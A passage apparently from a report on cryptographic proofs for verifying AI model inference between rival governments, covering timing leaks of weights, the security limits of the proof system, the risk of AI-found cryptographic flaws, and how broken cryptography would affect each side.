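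The time a proof takes can also leak information about the weights. Infobae reports that Anthropic knew of this risk and did not address it in the first version. A host could probably reduce the risk by releasing proofs at fixed times. FlashProve also doesn't hide the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers, which some developers keep secret.

Both governments would also have to accept the cryptography itself. Solberg estimates the error in Sable's proof system at about one in 2¹⁰³, using proven security limits. Those limits are still changing for this family of proofs. In August 2026 the Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opened a public challenge to raise one of these limits towards a 128-bit target, with Lean checking every entry.

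A government might also worry that its rival secretly knew of a weakness in the cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to find a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use or targets FlashProve, but a state with better AI may find such flaws first. The parties could make each commitment with two hash functions, one American and one Chinese, so that forging it would require breaking both.

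Broken cryptography would hurt the two sides differently. If the host found a way to forge proofs, the inspecting side would have no reliable check from then on. If the inspecting side found a way to recover the hidden data, it could do so from every proof it had already stored. Sixteen million proofs of 18.78 megabytes each total about 300 terabytes, and the compressed Llama 4 Maverick is roughly 200 gigabytes. The host would have handed over about 1,500 times as much data as the model contains, so the secrecy of the weights would depend entirely on the cryptography.
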